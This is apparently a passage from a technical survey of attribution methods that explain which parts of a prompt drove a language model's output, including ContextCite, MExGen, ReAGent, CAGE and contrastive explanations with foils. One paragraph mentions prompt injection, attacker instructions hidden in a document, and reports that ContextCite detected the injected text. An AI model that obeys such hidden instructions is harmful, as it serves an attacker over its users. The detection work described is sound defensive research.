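Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fit uses the Lasso, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero.

In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context has 98 sentences, but the method needs only 32 shortened versions. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the Lasso can work with so few because usually only a handful of sentences matter to any one statement. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a formula without interactions worked well.

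A typical version omits about half of the context, so, apart from the effect of the Lasso's penalty, the weights estimate Banzhaf values rather than the effect of deleting one sentence from an otherwise complete document. To explain a single statement, ContextCite holds the preceding part of the answer fixed and computes the probability of that statement alone. This corresponds to the contract in which only the prompt is eligible.

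Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two sets of questions and one set of news articles to summarise. They measured how far the probability of a statement fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. Using 32 shortened versions of the text, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. The second test favours ContextCite, which also learns from random deletions. Attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3.

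A sentence with a high score contributed to the answer but doesn't necessarily support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should get a high score even though it contradicts the answer. The method is therefore useful for finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. If the model answered from memory rather than from the document, no sentence should score highly.

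### From sentences down to words

Sentence scores don't show which words mattered, and scoring every word in a long document takes many model runs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that scores the sentences first, splits only the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mixture of large and small pieces. In a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 801 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 41 runs, and scoring the words of the top two sentences along with the other 38 sentences takes 78 more, for a total of 119.

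*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen in this way to explain short answers about a passage, scoring words only in the highest-scoring sentence. This saves work, but the method never scores the words in a sentence that scored low in the first round. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out may give both a score near zero and miss the words that mattered.

MExGen can use leave-one-out, a version of LIME or a version of the Shapley value. All three remove only one or a few pieces at a time, so the model's input stays much closer to the original text than in ContextCite, which removes about half of the document at a time.

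Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, an existing method that estimates Shapley values for spans of tokens. They deleted the text each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen did better on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On questions about short passages with Llama-3, for example, its three versions scored between 54.9 and 57.0, compared with 38.5 for PartitionSHAP. The version that uses plain leave-one-out was nearly as good as the other two throughout, so most of MExGen's advantage probably comes from how it divides up the text.

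They also asked two models to rank the parts of the input by importance to their own summaries. MExGen beat these self-explanations in every comparison, though DeepSeek-V3 came close on one dataset, scoring 13.5 against 14.1 for MExGen's best version.

### Plausible replacements for every token

ContextCite and MExGen delete text and may leave a document with holes in it. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replace words with plausible alternatives instead. Their method explains one generated token at a time and treats all earlier tokens as eligible, including those the model wrote. It starts with random scores and then repeats the same round many times. In each round it picks, say, 30% of the earlier tokens at random, replaces them with words that RoBERTa predicts, and measures the drop $\Delta p$ in the probability of the target token. The scores of the replaced tokens go up by

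$$\ln\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$$

and the scores of the others go down by the same amount. A drop from 80% to 30%, for example, moves every score by about 1.1. A token that really matters rises again and again, while the rest drift up and down. By default the method stops once it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still find the target among the model's three most likely next tokens. A final softmax makes all scores positive, so they do not show whether a low-scoring token was irrelevant or worked against the prediction.

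Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, all small by today's standards. Averaged over tasks or models, its results were the best in 17 of 18 comparisons with seven other methods. It did worse than other methods in some individual tests. For example, LIME did considerably better on one of the two measures when GPT-2 models continued short biographies.

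In Zhao and Shan's own comparison of replacements, random words from the vocabulary did better than RoBERTa's on one measure for all six models, and on the other for four of them, so the comparison does not show that plausible words give more faithful scores. RoBERTa clearly improved speed. With its words, the method stopped after 108 to 364 rounds on average, compared with 3,126 to 4,878 for random words. But at 250 rounds per token, an answer of 100 tokens would still take 25,000 rounds, each with at least one run of the model. ContextCite needs far fewer runs because a language model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing answer in a single run.

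### Influence through earlier sentences

Suppose a prompt reads "Anna has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. She gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10." To explain the second calculation, we keep the first one fixed, remove "Each box holds 4 pens" from the prompt, and look at the probability of "12 − 2 = 10". It may hardly change, because the model can still copy "12" from the first calculation. The removed sentence would then look unimportant, although the answer depends on it.

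CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tries to recover such indirect influence. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence in the prompt or answer. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Then it traces the influence back to the prompt.

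In the pens example, suppose "3 × 4 = 12" gets half of its influence from the sentence about Anna's boxes and half from the one about the pens in each box. Suppose also that "12 − 2 = 10" gets 60% from the first calculation and 40% from "She gives away 2 pens". The two sentences about the boxes then each contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% to the second calculation, and the sentence about giving away pens contributes 40%. If we counted only direct influence, that sentence would get all the credit among the three.

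For longer answers, CAGE adds up every path from one sentence to another. If the table $A$ holds the direct influences, the total is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the paths with one sentence in between, and so on. The series ends because influence only runs forward through the text.

The paper compares CAGE with simply adding up the direct scores, using five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. CAGE did better in all 80 deletion tests in the main results, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third. The paper also reports coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences whose credit was within 50% of an equal share, on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. On Llama 3 8B, it raised coverage from 0.26 to 0.44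 when the underlying method replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, but coverage stayed at about 0.15 with Integrated Gradients. Coverage is higher when credit is spread evenly, so some of the gain may come from CAGE's tendency to spread credit along many paths.

Dropping negative scores loses information, since a sentence can matter by making a conclusion less likely. The paper argues that negative scores would make the totals unstable as they multiply along the paths, and reports substantially worse results when they are kept. Because the influences are also forced to add up to 1, tiny effects of the prompt get scaled up to account for the whole answer even if the model recites it from memory. CAGE can therefore show how credit divides among the prompt sentences, but not whether the prompt mattered.

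A newer method for models that read images adds up paths in a similar way without forcing the influences on each token to sum to 1. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an officer's cap is critical evidence for the answer. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by the single strongest path, and 2nd when all paths were added up. This is one selected example, but it shows how evidence can reach an answer along many weak paths.

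### Re-scoring the old answer or writing a new one

All of these methods can re-score the original answer, which means computing how probable it would have been with a different input. The alternative is regeneration, which means letting the model write a new answer to the changed input and comparing the two texts. Nguyen treats regeneration as a separate contract and says that a test of an attribution for a whole answer should re-score the original.

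*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses a pure form of re-scoring. A prompt token's score is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt without this token's value})}$$

The lower probability follows the conditional rule, with the model under study supplying the replacements for the token. Because a language model predicts only from left to right, the method uses Bayes' rule to account for the words after the gap.

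Re-scoring is exact and unaffected by random sampling, but it can score an answer that the model would no longer write. If the tokenizer splits "Houston" into "Hous" and "ton", the model will give "ton" a probability close to 1 after "Hous", even if we have deleted every mention of the city from the context. Only the probability of "Hous" drops noticeably, and averaging over all the tokens of the answer dilutes this drop.

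Regeneration shows what a user would have received, and it also works with chatbots that return only text. For these, MExGen measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model is asked where Beyoncé was born and answers, "She was born and raised in Houston". When the sentence about Houston is removed, the new answer is "Not in the context", with a similarity of 0.01. When only "and raised" is removed, the model answers "She was born in Houston", with a similarity of 0.4. This answers the question just as well, but the similarity is much lower because the wording is different.

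In their experiments, rankings from re-scored log-probabilities correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings from text similarity, while the similarity measures correlated with one another at 0.68 to 0.95. Re-scoring and regeneration therefore seem to give quite different explanations, but the comparison also replaced a probability with a similarity measure, and either change could be responsible. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought the explanations from one similarity measure were more faithful and 35% chose those from log-probabilities, but this is evidence only of how plausible the explanations seemed to them.

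Sampling new answers and re-scoring the original one are closely related. If a model writes many new answers by sampling from its probabilities, the share that match the original word for word estimates the probability that re-scoring computes directly. The advantage of writing new answers is that one can count "She was born in Houston" and "Houston" as the same answer. Re-scoring measures the probability of a single wording, which might fall from 60% to 30% just because a paraphrase has become more likely.

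Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used regeneration to improve answers. They had Llama-3-8B answer questions with the whole context, kept only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores, and had it answer again. On two datasets of 1,000 questions each, the new answers were more accurate on average. Some of the new answers must therefore have differed from the originals, and those differences would lower the selected sentences' score in a test based on re-scoring.

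### Resampling a step of reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Deleting a step to test whether it mattered to the answer can give a misleading result. In the example of Anna's pens, deleting "3 × 4 = 12" barely changes the probability of the final answer, because the model can still read "12 − 2 = 10".

Resampling avoids this by discarding the later steps as well. It cuts the reasoning off just before the step and has the model continue from there many times, producing a different step and ending each time. It then does the same from just after the original step. The difference between the two sets of final answers is the effect of the step. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applies this method to individual sentences of a model's reasoning.

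Suppose that 80 of 100 continuations reach the answer 10 when "3 × 4 = 12" stays, and 72 of 100 do when the model has to write that step again. Keeping the step then raises the estimated chance of this answer by 8 percentage points. With so few samples, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

A step can have a small effect even if the original reasoning used it. The model may have found the same result by another route, or written "Three boxes of four pens make twelve", which is the same step in other words. If the earlier text makes a step almost inevitable, nearly every new attempt will contain it and its effect will be close to zero, just as "Kong" gets no credit after "Hong". One can exclude replacements that have the same meaning, but then the comparison depends on what the model writes in the rare cases where it does something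 else.

Resampling measures how much committing to a step changes the answer the model is likely to reach, given everything before that step. This includes the step's effect on later text, which re-scoring holds fixed. Resampling is therefore a good way to find where a model turned towards a wrong answer. It is less suited to explaining how one particular chain of reasoning led to its conclusion, because it compares against other chains the model might have written.

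## What changes when the question is "why this word rather than that one?"

Even when the output, the score and the treatment of the generated prefix are settled, a why-question can leave open which alternative the questioner has in mind. Suppose Anna has an appointment in town and takes the train because her car is at the garage. That explains why she took the train rather than driving, but not why she went into town rather than staying at home.

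The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that many why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that a good answer cites a cause that makes the difference between the two. Anna's appointment helped cause her train journey, but it does not explain why she took the train rather than driving, because it would also have led to a car journey. An answer can therefore be much shorter than a full list of causes.

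The same idea applies when a model reads "Can you stop the dog from" and predicts "barking". The word "from" matters a great deal because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But it supports "crying" about equally well, so it cannot explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", though "dog" probably can. Here "barking" is the target and "crying" is the foil. A contrastive attribution divides the difference between their scores among the input tokens.

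### Foils, counterfactual inputs and baselines

A foil is a different output for the same input. It is easy to confuse with two other kinds of contrast, which both involve a different input.

A counterfactual input is an edited version of the text that might change the model's prediction. For example, replacing "dog" with "baby" might make the model predict "crying". *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) distinguishes the search for such edits from contrastive explanation, which explains why the model predicted the target word instead of a specific alternative, called the foil.

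The other is the baseline, the input against which a method measures each token's effect. Merrick and Taly treat the baseline of a Shapley explanation as its contrast case, so the scores explain why the model's output differs between two inputs. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) draws a similar distinction for why-questions in general, between a foil, which could have happened instead, and a surrogate, which did happen in another, presumably similar situation. A baseline run resembles a surrogate because it has its own input and output.

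A contrastive attribution usually needs a baseline as well as a foil. Two people who both compare "barking" with "crying" may still get different scores for "dog" because one replaces it with a mask and the other with "baby".

### Subtracting one attribution from another

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods to use a foil. Their version of leave-one-out, contrastive erasure, gives token $i$ the score

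$$\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $y_t$ is the target, $y_f$ is the foil, $q$ is the model's score for a token, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with token $i$ zeroed out. Here are some invented logits for the dog sentence:

| What the model reads | "barking" | "crying" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text | 9 | 6 | 3 |
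| Without "from" | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Without "dog" | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

Removing "from" lowers "barking" by 5 points and "crying" by 4.8, so its contrastive score is only 0.2. Removing "dog" lowers "barking" by 2 and raises "crying" by 0.5, so its score is 2.5. The full text makes "barking" about 20 times as likely as "crying". Removing "from" reduces that ratio to 16, while removing "dog" reduces it to 1.6. Leave-one-out on "barking" alone would have ranked "from" above "dog", by 5 points to 2.

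The low score for "from" means only that this word hardly affects the choice between the two candidates. The prediction may still depend on "from" in other ways.

Yin and Neubig found a pattern like this in OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. For the same sentence, gradient × input attributed the prediction mostly to the last word before it. "Dog" stood out as a reason for "barking" when the foil was "crying", and "stop" stood out when the foil was "walking", presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

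Contrastive erasure is simply the target's leave-one-out score minus the foil's. The same subtraction works for any method that is linear in the score being explained:

$$a_i(z_t - z_f) = a_i(z_t) - a_i(z_f)$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution to token $i$, and $z_t$ and $z_f$ are the logits of the target and the foil. Shapley values have this property because of their linearity axiom. Gradient × input has it because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Integrated Gradients has it for the same reason, as long as both attributions use the same baseline.

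Swapping the target and the foil reverses the sign of every score and changes nothing else. Adding the scores for "barking" rather than "crying" to those for "crying" rather than "walking" gives the scores for "barking" rather than "walking". Leave-one-out needs no extra runs for additional foils, because each run already produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

Completeness carries over too, so contrastive Shapley values add up to the gap on the actual input minus the gap on the baseline, not to the whole gap on the actual input. If the model already scores "barking" 1 point above "crying" when every word is masked, and the gap on the actual input is 3, only 2 points are left to divide among the words. The remaining point is the baseline gap, which can be large when the target is a common word and the foil is a rare one.

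With gradient norms, one has to subtract the foil's slopes from the target's before taking the norm, because the norm measures only the size of a token's slopes. Yin and Neubig compute it by adding up the slopes' absolute values. Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, with slopes of 3 and −1 for the target and −1 and 3 for the foil. Both norms are 4, so subtracting them gives 0. But the differences between the slopes are 4 and −4, which have a norm of 8. Subtracting the final scores also fails for methods that drop negative scores, such as CAGE, or use the Lasso, such as ContextCite.

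### The contrast inside a log-probability

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that depends on the whole vocabulary:

$$\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

The last term is the same for every token that competes for the same position, so it cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another:

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = z_t - z_f$$

With a foil, it no longer matters whether the score is a logit or a log-probability, a choice that considerably reordered the tokens in Nguyen's experiment. A difference of plain probabilities is still a different score. The vocabulary terms cancel only if both tokens follow exactly the same text. When two whole answers are compared, the later tokens follow different words, so these terms no longer cancel.

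The formula also shows that a plain log-probability already involves a contrast. A word can raise it either by raising the target's logit or by lowering the logits of competing tokens. For gradients, the relation is exact:

$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_v p_v\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_v)$$

The slope of the log-probability is an average of contrastive slopes that uses every token in the vocabulary as a foil, weighted by its probability. The log-odds that ContextCite explains also make a contrast, between the original answer and all other answers combined.

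A leave-one-out score computed from a single logit doesn't compare the predicted word with any alternative, so an input word that raised every logit by 5 would score 5 without changing any probability.

To see how the scores differ, suppose that the model could choose only among "barking", "crying" and "now". Let the logit of "now" be 2 for the full text and 2 without "dog", but 6 without "from", because "Can you stop the dog now" is a natural question. Leave-one-out then gives these scores:

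| Score being explained | "from" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "barking" | 5 | 2 |
| Log-probability of "barking" | 2.08 | 0.43 |
| "barking" rather than "crying" | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| "barking" rather than "now" | 9 | 2 |

The log-probability compares "barking" with both alternatives at once. Removing "from" makes "now" by far the most likely word, so "from" gets most of the credit, and the scores barely show what favors "barking" over "crying". A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would be ungrammatical at any given point, so a single list of scores mixes evidence about grammar, number, tense and meaning. This is why Yin and Neubig think plain attributions are less informative for language models than for classifiers.

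### A test with grammatical evidence

Yin and Neubig tested their methods on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ by one word, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. One pair is "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". "Teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good explanation of why a model predicts "themselves" rather than "herself" should rank "teenagers" highly. They wrote rules to find such words for five grammatical phenomena, then calculated attributions for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

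One of their measures gives each sentence 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word. A sentence gets 1 if such a word comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Averaging their published results over the 11 types of sentence gives:

| Model | Random scores | Erasure | Contrastive erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Erasure without a foil barely beat random scores, which do well here because the sentences are short. Adding a foil improved erasure on nine of the 11 types for each model, and in most cases the gains from a foil were larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word.

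Adding a foil did not reliably improve the explanations, even for a choice as simple as "mouse" or "mice". In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the evidence against "mice" is "this", directly before the predicted word. On sentences of this type, plain gradient × input scored 0.98 for GPT-2, and adding a foil cut the score to 0.51. In "This person shouldn't criticize this upset child", an adjective separates the evidence from the noun. On this type, plain gradient × input scored only 0.35, and the foil raised it to 0.45. The likely reason is that plain gradient × input tends to credit the last word whatever the sentence, which looks like grammatical insight when that word happens to be the evidence. Contrastive erasure also did worse than random on the sentences without an adjective, at 0.35 against 0.44.

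The test's design also favours contrastive methods. These methods look for evidence for "themselves" as opposed to "herself", and "Teenagers" is that evidence. A plain attribution explains why the model predicted "themselves" at all, and "helping" may be a valid part of that explanation. Agreement with the rules of English grammar, like agreement with human annotators, is also evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

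*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) leaves out two of the sentence types for a related reason. In a sentence such as "Many people have hidden away", both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be "have" rather than "has", but the rules mark only "people".

Their own method, ALTI-Logit, uses the fact that each layer adds something to the final logits. It calculates how much each layer's update changes the difference between the target's and the foil's logits, then traces these changes back to the input tokens. In their example for a single predicted word, two internal vectors add 10 and 4 points to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 points. To get a contrastive score, they subtract the foil's result from the target's.

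Across GPT-2 and other models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version matched the grammatical evidence more consistently than contrastive erasure or the contrastive gradient methods. In one example, the evidence for choosing between "has" and "have" is the noun "report". The two gradient methods and erasure all missed it. They also gave different explanations for the same target and foil, so the choice of method can change the answer even after a foil makes the question more precise.

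### Do people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for a total of 4,000 judgements. GPT-2's prediction matched the original text in half of the cases, so students could not succeed just by choosing the better word.

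| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Students called it useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 46.50% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.62% | 64.88% |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 62.12% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.62% | 63.88% |

With erasure, adding the foil raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If the judgements were split equally among the five conditions, each had 800, and the gain is 12 more correct guesses. If all judgements were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 2.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. The judgements were not really independent, because the explanation stayed the same for all 40 sentences of a pair. Each condition therefore had only about 20 combinations of student and word pair, and some pairs were surely harder than others.

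Yin and Neubig allow for this with a statistical model that accounts for differences between students and between word pairs. It also puts the gain at 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. But the two analyses place the gain in different cases. The raw percentages suggest that contrastive erasure helped when GPT-2 was wrong (52.25% correct guesses against 47.25%) and hurt slightly when it was right (77.00% against 79.00%). The statistical model, which pools both methods, estimates a gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a small, uncertain loss when it was wrong. A real benefit is possible, but the evidence for it is weak and the estimated gain is small.

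Students called 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the plain ones, but they were only 1.5 points more accurate with the contrastive ones. This suggests that contrastive explanations gain more in persuasiveness than in practical value.

### When a foil changes almost nothing

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested the common claim that people naturally explain things by contrast. They asked annotators to mark the words in short biographies that explain why the person is, say, a nurse. In the contrastive version, the question was why the person is a nurse rather than a physician. They collected both kinds of annotation for 100 biographies.

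People marked four words on average when they had a foil, compared with eight when they did not. In the biography of a surgeon, for instance, they no longer marked "medical degree", since a physician has one too. But annotators who were asked different questions agreed with one another about as much as annotators who were asked the same question. The foil seems to have led people to mark fewer words but not different ones, and Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

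Next they compared plain and contrastive attributions for three families of classifier, each in three sizes. On reviews that were either positive or negative, the two kinds of attribution had a correlation above 0.99. We would expect this, because with only two labels, training affects the gap between their logits, and the logits often end up nearly equal and opposite. If the foil's logit is always minus the target's, the difference is twice the target's logit, so both kinds of attribution rank the words in the same order.

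With more labels, the rank correlations varied by model:

| Model | Five medical professions | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas T5 wrote the label as text. T5's logits therefore covered a full vocabulary, and many input words could support both the target and the foil. Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrast is particularly useful for models that generate text, which fits the low correlations for T5. However, three model families are not enough to establish this, because T5 differs from the others in more than its output.

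The foil also made less difference when the model was confident in its answer, particularly for RoBERTa. When the target and the runner-up are close, much of the evidence for the target probably also supports the runner-up, so subtracting the runner-up's scores removes more and can noticeably change the ranking. In one biography of a nurse, "worked" scored highest in RoBERTa's plain attribution, but "abortion" did in the contrastive one.

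### Who chooses the foil?

A foil can come from the model, from an answer key or from the person asking. Using the model's second choice shows what decided between two close candidates, although in a language model the second choice may be a trivial variant, such as "bark" for "barking". The correct answer is the natural foil for studying mistakes. Using the answer a user expected comes closest to the everyday why-questions that Lipton discussed, but the model may never have been likely to write that word.

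The choice of alternative can change the explanation completely, as in the example with "from" and "dog". *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives another example, a biography that a classifier has labelled "dentist". Medical training could explain why the label is "dentist" rather than "accountant", but not why it is "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

Whoever picks the foil can therefore steer the result. Suppose "she" raises a model's logits for "nurse" and "midwife" by 2 each and lowers its logit for "surgeon" by 1. A company that explains why its model chose "nurse" rather than "midwife" can report a score of 0 for "she", while an auditor who asks why it chose "nurse" rather than "surgeon" gets a score of 3. Both scores are correct, but only the auditor's shows that gender influenced the prediction. The danger is realistic because Eberle and colleagues found gendered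 words among the top five words in their models' explanations, most often for nurses and surgeons, while the human annotators marked none.

Small changes of foil often matter less. Yin and Neubig calculated contrastive attributions for many targets, with 10,000 foils each, and grouped the foils that produced similar scores. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself", "hers" and their capitalised forms. For "page", a group contained mostly plural nouns, such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". GPT-2 seems to use much the same evidence to rule out every word in such a group, so it hardly matters which one is the foil. Other groups had no such theme. For "five", one contained "the", "to", "a" and other common words. Explaining why the model predicted "five" rather than "the" would not help much in understanding why it did not predict "six".

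An explanation should therefore state which foil it uses, and include several if the choice could be controversial. With leave-one-out, this only takes a few more subtractions. Anyone who does not want to choose a foil can explain the log-odds instead, but this averages over the alternatives and gives the most likely ones the most weight.

Some foils are longer than one token. If a model writes "New York" where a user expected "New Jersey", both answers start with "New", so the comparison has to begin at the next token. If the user expected "a city on the Hudson", no single token captures the difference.

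### Explaining mistakes on recent benchmarks

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to mistakes that small open models made on standard benchmarks. Most of the mistakes came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each failed answer, four larger language models proposed the first token that made it go wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals. That token was the target, and the foil was the highest-ranked alternative that would have corrected the answer.

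Such a foil was often impossible to find:

| Benchmark | Failed answers | Usable for attribution | No suitable foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 (long agent tasks) | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

Tan and colleagues excluded the rest for other reasons, such as answers that never ended or errors with no clear starting point. They deliberately chose strict rules, and looser ones would admit more cases. But on two of the four benchmarks, about two-thirds of the failures had no single token that would have fixed the answer, so "why this word rather than the right one?" had no clear meaning for those failures.

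For the remaining cases, they used AttnLRP to attribute the difference in logits. This method works backwards through the model with a modified form of gradient × input. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did not get a negative score in this model, although it got a clearly negative one in the 4-billion-parameter model.

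To check how much the choice of foil mattered, Tan and colleagues tried three more pairs of target and foil for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.51 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. This is encouraging for mistakes with several reasonable corrections, but the sample is small. Reasonable corrections also resemble each other more than "midwife" and "surgeon" do, so the overlap may be lower for foils that differ that much.

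Two annotators then judged whether the scores revealed a reason for each mistake. They found one in most cases on three of the benchmarks, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. These judgements depend on what the annotators expected to see. They agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before discussing their criteria, and on 88% of the coding cases afterwards. A masking check on 60 failures gives some independent support. Masking an average of 1.7 of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to make the model prefer something other than its mistake, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary gradient method. But both methods explained the same contrast, so the check supports AttnLRP rather than the use of a foil.

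Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the smallest one's mistakes and found that the scores became more negative overall. They see this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. Part of the change is almost automatic, because the scores roughly add up to the difference in logits, which turns negative once a model gives the correct token the higher logit. The scores for the instruction are more informative. They went from slightly positive in the smallest model to clearly negative in the larger ones, as one would expect if those models used the instruction.

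Explanations were weakest in mathematics, where many mistakes remained unexplained. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it ranked 0 above the correct 1 as the next digit. Both digits depend on the same few numbers in the prompt, and the error lies in what the model did with them. Scores for the input tokens can show that the model used "1.0175" and "20", but not where the multiplication went wrong.

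## How much do methods disagree about the same prediction, and why?

For the review "Not bad", leave-one-out and the Shapley value gave "bad" opposite signs, even though both used the same four outputs. Comparing raw scores is a poor way to measure how common such conflicts are, because one method may divide up a logit and another a probability, and only some methods produce scores that add up to a fixed total.

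Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods in their jobs. All but one said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. They instead look at which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

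### Comparing two lists of scores

Here are invented scores from two methods for the same prediction about "The film was not bad". The ranks use each score's absolute value.

| Token | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 5 | −0.2 | 4 |
| film | 0.8 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| was | −0.3 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| not | 3.0 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| bad | 1.5 | 2 | −1.4 | 2 |

Krishna and colleagues turned the interview answers into a set of measures. Four of them look only at the $k$ highest-ranked features in each list. With $k = 3$, they give:

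| Measure | Share of the top three that both lists contain... | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | at any rank and with any sign | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | at the same rank | 1/3 ("bad") |
| Sign agreement | with the same sign | 2/3 ("film" and "not") |
| Signed rank agreement | at the same rank and with the same sign | 0/3 |

Rank correlation uses the whole list. If $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of tokens, Spearman's version is

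$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times 24} = 0.5$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's version compares the tokens two at a time. Six of the ten pairs are in the same order in both lists and four are in the opposite order, so the correlation is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

The same two lists therefore agree perfectly by one measure and not at all by another. The scores also depend on the settings. With $k = 1$, feature agreement drops to 0, because the top word is "not" in one list and "film" in the other, and with $k = 5$ it has to be 1. Ranking the tokens from most positive to most negative instead of by size lowers Spearman's correlation from 0.5 to 0.1, because "bad" is then second in one list and last in the other.

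Two random orderings still agree to some extent. Their feature agreement averages $k/n$ and their rank agreement averages $1/n$, which are 0.6 and 0.2 in this example.

### How often people run into it

Krishna and colleagues say they did the first study of how often methods disagree in practice and what people do about it. Of the 25 data scientists in the study, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. All 25 worked for technology or finance companies in the United States.

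The researchers then compared six methods on several models, including one that sorts news items into four topics. This model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. They set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

They interpret this as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words, which is too strong. Suppose two methods rank the same ten words in the same order, but one puts an extra word first. Every shared word then moves down one place in that list, so rank agreement is zero even though the lists share ten of their eleven words. Random lists of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02.

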